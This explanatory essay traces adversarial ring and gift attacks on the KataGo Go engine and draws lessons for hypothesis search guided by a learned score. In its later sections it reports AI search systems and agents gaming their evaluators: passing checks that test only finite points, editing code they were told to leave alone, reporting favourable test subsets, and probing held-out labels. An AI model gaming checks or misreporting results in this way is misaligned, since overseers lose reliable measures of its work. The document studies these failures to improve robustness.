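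The old adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to collapse, after which the retrained engine never lost to it. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against a network from May 2023, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* extended this attack to two later networks. In the table, extra training is the computation used beyond that for the starting adversary, in days on one graphics processor (GPU-days).

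| KataGo network | New attack | Win rate by engine's visits | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 47% at 4,096 | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Gift (no ring) | 91% at 512 | about 1,700 |
| December 2023 | Ring around a nearly fixed shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 293 |

Each attack, including the starting adversary, used between 6% and 13% of the computation used to train the engine. The December 2023 network plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits, so all these results come from an engine that no human could beat in ordinary play.

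These win rates are lower than the 97% that the original adversary achieved at 4,096 visits against the undefended engine. The team thinks retraining makes attacks more complicated and may narrow the range of attacks that work. The ring attack on the December 2023 network supports this, since the adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time. The attack on the May 2024 network was still improving when the team ended the run. Further training would have meant playing against an engine with more visits, which takes more computation per game.

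In February 2024, Wu added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits. The decline was faster than after the original attack. The added training still didn't stop the oblong ring attack, which also worked against older networks. At 65,536 visits, that attack won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, more than the adversary trained to beat that network.

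### The gift attack

The gift attack relies on superko, a rule that forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position, and does not involve a ring. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones at once. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but superko forbids it here because that would restore the position from before KataGo played the gift stone. The adversary uses the free turn to save a group that had looked dead and takes the lead.

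The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids. The gift wouldn't help KataGo even without the rule, and a human would connect the stones instead. One possible reason for the mistake is that superko rarely changes the best move in ordinary games, so self-play gives the network little practice with positions where it does.

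To encourage exploration, the team trained the gift adversary from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had settled on rings. The new adversary found a different weakness, but its attack worked much less well at high visits than the ring attacks. It also transferred poorly to other KataGo networks, although Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions. Probably the older networks shared the weakness, but the adversary had specialized in steering one network into it.

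During training, this adversary also learned to use long ko fights to prolong games to the limit of about 900 moves. The program then scored the unfinished board, so in principle the adversary could have won from a position it would have lost if play had continued. When the team counted such games as losses, the share of games that reached the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when the penalty was made larger than for any ordinary loss. Game results are a much better ground truth than a learned score, but the result of a cut-off game only approximates that of a finished one.

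### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's own repair always trails the latest published attack. The team therefore tried to run the whole contest in advance. Starting from the undefended engine and the cyclic-adversary, it repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the engine until its win rate against the current adversary levels off. The adversary plays in 18% of the games, and the engine plays itself in the rest.
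2. Train the adversary against the improved engine until it wins again or the computing budget runs out.

The 18% came from preliminary tests. The engine often became much weaker in ordinary play when more than about a fifth of the training data came from games against an adversary, and it learned the defence more slowly when the share was 5% or less.

Each retrained engine beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though the adversary's general play was terrible. It also remained vulnerable when it searched with very few visits.

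All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they built them differently. An early one made a very large group inside the ring. Some later ones started with territory of their own and let the engine cut off part of it. Two others put ko fights inside the ring, and the last one tended to make a tiny diamond of stones. A human who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against the others, but the engine had to learn each variant separately.

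The team tested the final engine with three adversaries. One was the ninth adversary, which the engine had never trained against. The other two were closer to outside attackers because they trained only against the final engine, without access to the versions from earlier rounds.

| Adversary | At 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Computation, as share of engine's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
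| Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Trained from an early checkpoint | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Trained from the finished cyclic-adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The 81% attack exploits the bamboo joint, a normally strong shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-space gap. If the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player connects at the other. The adversary lets the engine build a large ring that includes several such joints, then threatens to split one. The engine connects as usual, but the connecting move fills the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring. The engine could have escaped by capturing one of the many adversary stones that had only one liberty left.

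### What the partial success means

Extra search helped the defence most against the two attackers that had access only to the final engine. Going from 512 to 4,096 visits cut their win rates from 81% to 4% and from 91% to 5%. That is a gain of about 900 to 1,000 Elo points per tenfold increase in visits, compared with roughly 490 for an early KataGo network in ordinary play and 135 for the undefended engine against the original ring attack. At several thousand visits, the engine is therefore fairly safe from these two attacks.

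Against the ninth adversary, the gain was only about 100 points for each tenfold increase in visits. These figures cover different ranges of visits, but the team also found in its own comparison that the strongest adversaries were harder to overcome with extra search than a fixed-budget copy of the engine was. Search corrects some of the engine's errors quickly, but others remain at 65,536 visits.

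The two failed attacks don't show that the final engine is safe from outsiders at high visits either. Their progress had levelled off, but the original cyclic-adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found the strategy that beat KataGo. The team couldn't predict which runs would produce attacks that hold up against deep search. Adversaries that trained longer, or started from a network that could already beat a strong engine, succeeded more often, with exceptions. An adversary that started from the undefended engine's own network made no progress in 50 million steps, so starting with a strong Go player didn't help.

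The 26% in the table counts the original adversary and all nine attack rounds. Eight of those rounds also count towards the engine's compute, because the engine trained against the adversaries they produced. The last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, but an outsider wouldn't have had the eight earlier adversaries to start from.

The repair also weakened the engine. At 4,096 visits each, the repaired engine lost 66% of its games to the undefended one, a deficit of about 115 Elo points. This tradeoff isn't inherent to Go, since perfect play would be both strong and impossible to exploit. It came from the training method, which included fewer kinds of self-play games than KataGo's usual training. Wu had to keep KataGo strong for its ordinary users and seeded a much smaller share of games with rings.

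### A transformer instead of convolutions

The engines known to lose to the ring attack all use, or probably use, convolutional networks, whose layers combine information from neighbouring points. Wu's explanation is that this local processing leads the network to count a ring's liberties several times. In a transformer, every part of the board can exchange information with every other part in a single layer.

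To test this explanation, the team trained a transformer-based Go engine from scratch by self-play. Training took 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's, and the engine is weaker than KataGo given the same computation. The team estimates that it reaches top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as just short of superhuman at that setting, while *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan et al., 2024) calls it superhuman.

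At 512 visits, the engine lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic-adversary, which had never played it. Amateurs beat this adversary, so even a few wins against a professional-level engine suggest a shared weakness. After 409 GPU-days of further training, a new version of the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11.

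An engine without convolution has the same weakness, so convolution can't be the only cause, though it may make the problem worse. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer blocks in a ten-block network. They compared it with a purely convolutional one on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published. The adversary's "attack probability" was 23.9% against the hybrid and 70.4% against the convolutional network, and the hybrid's error in recognizing rings was less than half as large. The hybrid was also the stronger player.

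Those 24 games came from an existing adversary, so the result resembles KataGo's success against the old attack. An adversary trained against the hybrid might do much better. The self-play transformer had also lost only a few games to the old adversary before the new one trained against it. The team doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

### Why rings stay hard

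One remaining explanation is that the engine learns by self-play, and neither copy sets ring traps for the other to learn from. The weakness appears across engines that learned this way, including the transformer, which fits this explanation.

It can't be the whole explanation, because the engine in the nine-round experiment faced an opponent that built rings in every round. The networks of Ju and colleagues are also evidence against it, because they learned 19 × 19 Go from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play, and the convolutional one still did badly on the ring games. But rings are rare in human games too, so both results are compatible with a broader explanation, that the training games contain too few rings, whoever plays them.

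The other explanation is that the network seems to learn something closer to a list of shapes from the rings it does see, whereas a human learns the general idea of a ring with too few liberties and applies it to new shapes. Each round of retraining stopped one variant, and the next adversary won with another that a human would consider nearly the same.

As an invented example, suppose a ring position has five features, such as the size of the ring, the group inside it and the number of outside liberties, each with three variants that matter. That makes 243 combinations. If each round of retraining teaches the engine one combination and the engine doesn't generalize, nine rounds cover less than 4% of them. An adversary would have little trouble finding one the engine hasn't learned.

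The explanations are compatible, since self-play explains why the original training lacked rings, and poor generalization explains why adding a few kinds of ring doesn't fix the rest. The evidence for poor generalization is indirect, though, because the team inferred it from games and didn't examine how the networks represent rings. The faster repair in 2024 suggests that some learning carries over, unless Wu added more or better-chosen positions that time.

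### What each side pays

A developer can train the engine to stop a known attack with a small fraction of the compute needed to find it. Over the nine rounds, training the engine took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much.

But a developer who wants to stop attacks before anyone uses them also has to spend compute finding them, and has to find all the important ones, while an attacker needs only one that works. The compute needed for a new attack on KataGo's official networks didn't rise as the repairs accumulated. It was 1,155 GPU-days in 2023 and 293 for the May 2024 network, where the win rate was also higher. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the attack team had improved its training settings in the meantime and started the later run from an adversary that already beat one retrained network.

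Computing attacks was the bottleneck in the nine-round experiment, so the team mainly proposes finding attacks with less computation and training against many more of them. One option is latent adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal activations until the network makes a mistake, avoiding the long search for real positions that cause one. Some of these perturbations may not correspond to any possible board, and it isn't known whether training on them would help with actual rings.

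The team also suggests changing self-play itself. One method, PSRO, keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly adds a new one trained to beat a mixture of the old ones. It could discover ring attacks without human help, but each addition requires training a new attack, which took 568 GPU-days on average in the nine-round experiment. DeepNash, which reached a high level at the board game Stratego, instead approximates a Nash equilibrium directly. Stratego's game tree is about 10^175 times larger than Go's, so size alone shouldn't rule the method out for Go.

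A defender could also update the engine while someone is attacking it. This would help a private engine whose operator sees every game, but it would do little for KataGo, because anyone can download its networks and attack them offline.

### KataGo since May 2024

The strongest KataGo networks in the study have 18 blocks of layers. The team left out a larger 28-block design, released in May 2024, because their attack software didn't support the new version of KataGo. The peer-reviewed version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, published in April 2025, reaches the same conclusion, that no defence withstood adaptive attacks.

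KataGo has continued to improve since then. According to its update log, it released a stronger 28-block network in March 2026 and began using a 40-block one for self-play in April. By July 2026, volunteers had contributed about 95 million training games to the run. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, KataGo has also released transformer-based networks, which give much stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often.

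None of these announcements includes a test against a ring attack. KataGo's published ratings don't measure resistance to one either, because they come from games between KataGo networks. They would not reflect an opponent that beats KataGo but loses to every ordinary engine, and the project warns that rating networks this way may inflate the ratings slightly. The earlier transformer engine gives some reason to doubt that the new design removes the weakness, but that engine was small and had little training. The new networks may resist ring attacks better, but the published attacks on older networks don't show whether they do.

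Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He received a two-stone handicap and won the deciding game by 11.5 points with calm, territorial play. Some analysts had thought that a human might need six stones. The match measures the gap in ordinary strength, but it does not test the engine's resistance to ring attacks.

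## What the cases predict for hypothesis search guided by an internal score

The studies so far could check a learned score against an answer key or a finished game. Hypothesis search, which generates candidate explanations of data and keeps the highest-scoring ones, usually has no such check. Here the score is internal, meaning the system's own neural network produces it.

The network has to estimate how probable each explanation is given the data, which is its posterior probability. By Bayes' rule, for a hypothesis H and data D,

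P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) · P(H).

The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the data. If hypothesis A makes the data 100 times as likely as hypothesis B does but has a tenth of B's prior, A's posterior probability is ten times B's. The posterior is the ground truth, and for most interesting hypotheses nobody can compute it exactly.

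### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system of this kind, called "Scientist AI", as a safer alternative to AI agents that pursue goals in the world. It would only explain data and estimate probabilities. Its world model generates causal theories, and its inference machine, a neural network, answers questions by approximating an average of the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability.

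The proposal is a research plan. According to it, researchers have so far used the methods it relies on only for short theories in narrow domains.

The prior favours simple theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. To generate theories, Bengio and colleagues suggest GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to a given score. They say this approach aims to find all the ways of scoring well, whereas maximizing a reward can settle on a single solution.

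Bengio and colleagues expect that at scale the inference machine may itself estimate the likelihoods. A theory covers only some aspects of the world, and calculating its likelihood exactly would require summing over everything the theory leaves open. With estimated likelihoods, the search would select theories using a learned score. If a program could instead calculate the prior and likelihood exactly, only the generator would be a learned approximation, and anyone could recheck a suspicious theory.

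They discuss several kinds of error:

- The generator may miss good theories, because it learns about a region of possible theories only by sampling there or by generalizing from similar regions. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories as candidates.
- The system may find roughly the right theory but get details wrong. Confidence intervals around its probabilities could then show where to be cautious.
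- Planning with an overconfident world model can discover "false treasures", rewards that exist only in the model. Keeping many theories, each with its own weight, is meant to prevent this.
- The inference machine may underestimate the likelihood of theories that take a lot of computation to apply. Bengio and colleagues treat this partly as a benefit, since it favours chemistry over quantum equations for predicting large molecules.

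They also argue that more computation makes the system more trustworthy. The training objective has a single best solution, at which the network's probabilities are exactly right, and more training brings the network closer to it. This argument applies to computation used for training. Best-of-N uses the extra computation to search with a fixed score, which can make the results worse.

Bengio and colleagues propose refining a Scientist AI's answers at run time with methods similar to the tree search in AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go. They also note that adjusting a GFlowNet's "temperature", which controls how strongly it favours high scores, can turn it into an approximate optimizer, and that sampling highly probable plans might mimic reward maximization.

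### One overrated hypothesis in a million

Suppose the score estimates the natural logarithm of prior times likelihood. The best sound hypothesis correctly scores 10. One proposal in a million should score −20 but scores 15, and the network scores all the others correctly. That 35-point error makes the average error over all proposals only 0.000035. A test on 10,000 random proposals would have a 99% chance of finding no error.

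If one proposal in a million is faulty, a search that draws 1,000 proposals has a 0.1% chance of drawing a faulty one, and a search that draws three million has a 95% chance. To work out the results for searches between these sizes, suppose also that one proposal in a hundred is the best sound hypothesis and that the rest have both a score and a true value of 0. The search returns the highest-scoring proposal.

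| Proposals drawn | Chance of returning the faulty hypothesis | Average learned score | Average deserved score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| 1 million | 63% | 13.2 | −9.0 |
| 3 million | 95% | 14.8 | −18.5 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 proposals, the learned score hardly changes, and the loss in quality is too small to detect without a large test. Beyond 10,000, the learned score rises while the deserved score falls sharply.

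Sampling hypotheses in proportion to e^score, instead of maximizing the score, limits the damage but doesn't remove it. The faulty hypothesis still gets 148 times the weight of the best sound one, so if the sampler has only those two to choose from, it returns the faulty one 99% of the time. If there are 1,000 sound hypotheses that each score 10, the share falls to 13%. Keeping many hypotheses therefore protects the system best when many good ones compete, and does little when the data seem to point to one.

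Training a generator on the score also makes it propose the faulty hypothesis more often. In these two examples, a GFlowNet that has found the hypothesis and matched the score perfectly proposes it 13% or 99% of the time, instead of once in a million draws. Similarly, the language models trained on a process reward model learned to produce rare, overrated answers.

### Five predictions

The cases from Go and language models suggest how a system like this would behave.

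1. *Good average accuracy doesn't limit the error at the maximum.* KataGo judged ordinary games well enough to be superhuman, yet it was often 99% sure of winning one move before it lost a ring of stones.
2. *When the score alone selects, quality rises and then falls as the budget grows.* The GSM8K verifier's accuracy peaked at 400 samples.
3. *Scores of half-built hypotheses mislead more than scores of finished ones.* In maths reasoning, step scores predicted the outcome less well the further they were from the end.
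4. *Patching known errors leaves related ones.* Retrained Go engines resisted the old ring attack and lost to new ones.
5. *Search that brings in new evidence behaves better than search that reselects.* Extra visits let KataGo see the consequences of a move, while extra samples in best-of-N only gave the verifier more chances to be wrong.

The evidence from Go involves an opponent trained to win, but a hypothesis search has no opponent. Cases from translation, puzzle solving and automated discovery show whether the same problems arise without one.

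### Exact search in translation

A neural translation model writes one word at a time and gives each possible next word a probability. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities. Translation programs use this product as a learned score and search for a sentence that scores high. They normally use beam search, which can miss the highest-scoring sentence.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds the translation the model scores highest among all possible translations. It starts from the result of a beam search, explores other translations word by word, and abandons each branch once its score drops below that of the best finished translation so far. This never discards the best translation, because every added word multiplies the score by a number below one, so a partial translation's score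 can only fall further. The search was too slow for practical use.

They used it to translate 2,169 sentences from English to German. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | Sentences where it missed the top-scoring translation | Empty translations returned | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, one word at a time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 kept | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
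| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the model gave its highest probability to an empty translation. Beam search worked well because it failed to find the empty translations. In nine out of ten cases where it missed the top-scoring translation, that translation was empty.

Quality also fell gradually as the beam in ordinary beam search got larger. According to the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), the BLEU score of one English–German model peaked with a beam of 10, and larger beams made the translations too short. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, even a beam of 100 missed the translation the model scored highest for 54% of sentences, so most users would never have seen how far quality could fall.

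A hypothetical example shows how an empty translation can score higher than a correct one. If a model gives each of 20 correct words a probability of 0.7, and the same to the marker that ends the sentence, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0006. An empty translation needs only the end marker, so it scores higher if the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start. A test of the model's next-word predictions would hardly detect this error, because the model still puts 99.9% of its probability on continuing.

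Better models gave the empty translation the highest score less often, but a larger and highly optimized model still did so for 25.8% of sentences. The main model did so for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to repair the search, first by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. With this limit, exact search still returned many translations only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. The limit excluded empty translations but did not correct the general bias toward short output.

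Length normalization, which divides the logarithm of the score by the sentence length, addresses the general cause and removed most of the damage, unlike the repair aimed at empty output. On the 48% of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Beam search without normalization scored 37.0, so a gap remained, and they conclude that the model still has the underlying fault. Exact search also matched beam search when they fixed the translation's length to the one beam search had chosen, so nearly all the harm came from comparing translations of different lengths.

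Hypothesis search could have a similar bias towards theories that are too short. In the Scientist AI, every extra bit of a theory halves its prior, so a longer theory has to make the data more likely to compensate. Suppose a theory takes 40 bits to state and makes the data 2^60 times as likely as an empty theory does. Its posterior should be 2^20 times as high. If the inference machine estimates the gain in likelihood as only 2^30, it will rate the empty theory as 1,024 times more probable. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to underestimate the likelihoods of theories that take a lot of computation to use, which are often the detailed ones. Nobody has tested whether the resulting errors would be this large.

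The comparison is imperfect because a translation model estimates how likely a text is, not how good it is. Good translations also split their probability among many wordings, while the empty translation has only one. Some of the failure therefore comes from searching for the single most probable text rather than from errors in the network. Many versions of a theory that differ only in small details can split probability in the same way, which is another reason to average over theories instead of picking one.

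### Value errors in puzzle search

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (*Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, 2021) trained a value network to estimate how far a position is from the solution, and used its estimates to guide a best-first search.

A step towards the solution raised the network's estimate by 1.34 on average. This was smaller than the noise, since the estimates for nearby positions equally far from the solution had a standard deviation of 2.43. In 64% of cases, at least one nearby position that was no closer to the solution got a higher value than the best next move.

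Czechowski and colleagues responded by comparing positions further apart. A second network proposes subgoals, which are positions several moves ahead, and the search evaluates those instead of single moves. When they compared the nearby positions with one four steps closer to the solution, the chance of a misleading estimate fell from 64% to 29%. On solution paths for a theorem-proving benchmark, the estimate moved in the wrong direction 32% of the time over one step and 2% over four.

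They also tested the idea in an artificial grid where they could control the noise. Ordinary best-first search solved 99.9% of the problems at a noise level of 3, 14.2% at 10, and 0.6% at 20. The search with subgoals still solved 98.3% at 20. The artificial subgoal generator always included one good subgoal among its proposals, which real generators don't guarantee.

Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, got a similar result by adding noise to trained value networks. Best-first search went from solving nearly all the puzzles to solving none. Even without added noise, the network's estimates became inconsistent when the training solutions came from several puzzle solvers, some of which took much longer routes than others.

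Zawalski and colleagues describe a systematic error in a value network for Sokoban, where a box pushed into the wrong corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network trained only on successful solutions, which contain no dead ends, so nothing taught it to rate them low. Dead ends made up 18.5% of the positions visited by best-first search and 22.0% for Monte Carlo tree search, compared with 8.9% for the best subgoal method. A network that learned to judge theories only from successful ones might have the same gap, because it would rarely have seen a theory that looked promising and then failed.

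These puzzles give mixed support to the prediction about half-built hypotheses. Estimates made far from the solution misled the search, but Gupta and Li (2024) found in *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Large Language Models* that accuracy near the goal mattered most. They studied A\*, a search that adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining. They started with perfect estimates for mazes and added random errors everywhere except in one third of the route.

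| Part of the route with perfect estimates | Search efficiency | Mazes solved by a shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.74 | 100% |
| First third | 0.86 | 28.6% |
| Middle third | 0.92 | 29.3% |
| Last third | 1.22 | 28.1% |

Search efficiency is the number of positions a standard A\* search examines divided by the number this search examines, averaged over mazes, so higher is better. The table shows the largest errors tested. At every error level, perfect estimates in the last third helped the search more than perfect estimates in the first third. The share of shortest paths hardly depended on which third was accurate.

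This result is consistent with the finding that early scores are less accurate, because Gupta and Li gave every part of the route errors of the same size. It suggests that early errors do less harm in a search that can go back. A\* keeps the positions it has passed over and can return to them, whereas beam search discards them. Scoring fragments badly should therefore do less harm in a hypothesis search that keeps the ones it rejects, though such a search needs more memory and computation.

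Value errors in these puzzles also never led to a false solution, because the rules determine whether a puzzle is solved. The search either finds a real solution or runs out of budget. If a hypothesis search instead uses its internal score to decide when it has succeeded, the same errors could make it stop at a wrong answer.

### Discovery searches that exploited their evaluator

Researchers also use language models to search for programs, algorithms and scientific results. Most of the evaluators in these searches are programs written by people rather than learned scores, but the searches still test what happens when selection is strong and the measure of a discovery is imperfect.

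*The Little Scientist* (2026) is the closest match to the worked example. Language-model agents wrote software to find the DNA patterns that proteins called transcription factors bind to. A benchmark with 15 synthetic factors scored the software, and a larger one with 53 showed whether the scores carried over. The agents repeatedly improved some programs against the smaller benchmark and wrote others in a single attempt.

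Scores on the small and large benchmarks agreed for most of the 197 single-attempt programs but not for those with the highest scores. In one group of 114 programs, the program that scored best on the small benchmark did badly on the large one. When the researchers simulated drawing N programs from this group and keeping the one that scored best on the small benchmark, its score on the large benchmark fell as N grew. In the other group, which contained no such program, the score rose and then levelled off. Independent draws and a single selection were enough to cause the decline, without any repeated optimization.

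The decline comes from one faulty program, so it can't show how common such programs are. But it fits the prediction that a score's average accuracy gives little information about its error on the highest-scoring candidate.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps those that score best. Some problems require a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the evaluator checked it only at a finite set of points. The search could then find functions that passed the check without satisfying the condition. The system also exploited cheap language models that some evaluators consulted, a direct example of search exploiting a learned judge.

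*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports the same problem among AlphaEvolve users. One user said that AlphaEvolve had written a new kind of list with its own definition of length. The developers had collected common tricks of this sort in the instructions for a second model, which reviewed each evaluator before the search started. This review caught many known tricks, but new ones still commonly emerged during the search. These users' accounts show that patching was incomplete, but they don't include counts that would show how much it helped.

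*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) gives a more detailed example. The search evolved programs that decide which parts of a text a language model keeps in its limited working memory. The evaluator never checked whether a program stayed within the memory limit, and the search found a program that exploited this. The researchers added the check, fixed the affected programs and reran the tests. In a separate failure, a later program scored higher by changing code that the search was supposed to leave alone, and the researchers returned to an earlier program.

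An evolutionary search can also spread an exploit, because it builds new candidates from the current best ones and a single overrated program can become the parent of most later ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a countermeasure in which a second agent reads each program that passes the evaluator and removes suspected exploits before the search builds on them. The second agent is also a learned judge, so a search that runs long enough might find programs that both the evaluator and the agent wrongly accept.

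In a pilot study for *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an agent tried to improve the reported results of 12 scientific tasks, using the original code and data. On five of the tasks, it gamed the evaluation severely. Sometimes it reported results only for a favourable part of the test set, used information from the test data to choose a model, or changed how the metric worked. Many of the original projects lacked clear metric definitions and fixed data splits, so the result reflects weaknesses in ordinary scientific code as much as the agent's behaviour.

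Choosing the right evaluator is sometimes enough to avoid these problems. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for mathematical objects that a program can check exactly. If the checker is correct, a bad proposal can't get a high score, so the search can propose anything, from fixed patterns to random changes. The checker covers only the objects themselves, so mathematicians still had to turn patterns in those objects into general statements and prove them.

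### How far the evidence supports each prediction

In the table, "measured" means an experiment showed the effect, "inferred" means it follows from the cases by analogy or calculation, and "untested" means the evidence does not settle the question. No entry in the last column is "measured" because none of the experiments above used a learned estimate of a posterior probability.

| Prediction | In searches without an opponent | In search by a learned posterior score |
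|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy doesn't limit the error at the maximum | Measured in translation and DNA software | Inferred |
| Quality rises, then falls, when the score alone selects | Measured in maths answers and translation; DNA software showed the fall | Inferred |
| Scores of half-built candidates mislead more | Measured in maths reasoning, mixed in puzzles | Untested |
| Patches leave related errors | Measured in translation, reported in program search | Inferred |
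| New evidence helps more than reselection | Inferred from separate experiments | Untested |

The prediction about half-built hypotheses is "untested" because a partial theory can differ from a partial proof. Three of a theory's ten causal claims may already predict some data, so the search can score those predictions, whereas the first three steps of a proof don't yet have a result to check. Early scores may be quite reliable for a hypothesis if data can test its parts separately.

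The prediction about new evidence is also harder to apply to hypotheses than to Go. Extra computation adds evidence only if the search derives new predictions and checks them against something outside the network. If the search writes a longer justification and the same network rates it, the result may only be more text that the network can rate incorrectly.

### No opponent steers the search

Rare errors are less of a danger to a hypothesis search with a fixed generator than they were to KataGo. KataGo's adversary could steer games into rare positions, but the search finds an overrated hypothesis only by chance. If the faulty hypothesis in the example occurred once in a billion proposals instead of once in a million, three million draws would find it only 0.3% of the time.

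This protection weakens if the generator learns from the score, because training or evolution can then make a rare fault common, which is part of what an adversary would do. The adversary against KataGo was still more dangerous in one respect, because it learned from real game results, which favoured errors that made the engine lose. Learning only from the score does not favour harmful errors over harmless ones.

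### Proposals may stay near the training data

If the generator mostly proposes familiar kinds of theory, the scoring network mostly has to score theories like those it was trained on. The Scientist AI could go further, because Bengio and colleagues would train the inference machine on synthetic data from the world model, which could include the same kinds of theory that it has to score. A search that samples hypotheses in proportion to their scores is also less likely to end up at unusual hypotheses than a search for the single maximum.

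KataGo is evidence against relying on synthetic data to remove a network's errors. Bengio and colleagues use Go to illustrate the advantage of learning from such data, because the rules fit on a page and a program can generate as many games as its developers have the computing power to run. KataGo had this advantage, with a perfect model of the game and tens of millions of games against itself, and it still misjudged rings of stones because its own play rarely produced them. In a Scientist AI, the generator would choose which theories the network practises on. If the generator seldom proposed some class of theories during training, the network would remain unfamiliar with that class, and a later, larger search might reach it.

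A system that searches for new scientific explanations must eventually propose unusual ones, so a limit that keeps its proposals typical would also exclude some of the best.

### Data can refute a hypothesis

In the worked example, the faulty hypothesis leads the best sound one by 5 points on a natural-log scale. If a new experiment has a result with a probability of 50% under the sound hypothesis and 1% under the faulty one, the lead shrinks by the logarithm of 50, or 3.9 points. A second such result brings the total shift to 7.8 points, which puts the sound hypothesis ahead. New data can thus correct the ranking of an overrated hypothesis even if nobody repairs the network.

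Testing two hypotheses on new data works only if they predict different results and a reliable calculation gives the probability of those results under each. If the network that overrated one hypothesis also estimates how well that hypothesis predicts the new data, it may repeat the mistake. The new data must also differ from the original data enough to expose shortcuts. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes research agents that found shortcuts in a dataset, such as always giving the most frequent answer in a maths set. Solutions based on the shortcut also did well on held-out data, because those data came from the same source.

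Agents in such systems have also used the score to find held-out labels, by submitting both possible labels for an example and seeing which scored higher. If a search is scored on the same held-out data often enough, those data no longer provide an independent test.

A good total score can also hide a refutation. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) points out that an average over different kinds of case can favour the worse candidate. Suppose a theory about a drug raises accuracy from 80% to 85% for the 90% of patients who have the common form of a disease, and lowers it from 80% to 50% for the rest. Average accuracy rises to 81.5%, and only checking each group separately would reveal the failure. Similarly, a likelihood multiplies over observations, so a theory's gains on many easy cases can make up for its losses on a few that would have refuted it.

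Bengio and colleagues plan for the system to actively look for refutations. It would propose experiments with a probability that rises with their information gain, which is how much each experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. People would then run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the data. Unlike best-of-N, a hypothesis search could then bring in evidence from outside the network in each round.

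However, the system would use its own probabilities to judge which experiments are informative. If the sound and the faulty hypothesis from the example are the only two candidates, the system gives the faulty one a probability of 99.3%. Even an experiment that decides between them perfectly then has an expected information gain of only about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit if the two were equally probable. The system would therefore assign almost no value to the experiment that would expose the error, much as KataGo's 99% confidence gave it no reason to spend more time on a ring in danger.

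Confidence intervals could counter this by showing how uncertain the system's 99.3% estimate is. But calibrating them requires hypotheses whose true posterior is known, and a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none of the faulty kind. The system could also reserve a share of experiments for testing the leading hypothesis, regardless of their expected information gain. This would not depend on the network detecting its own error.
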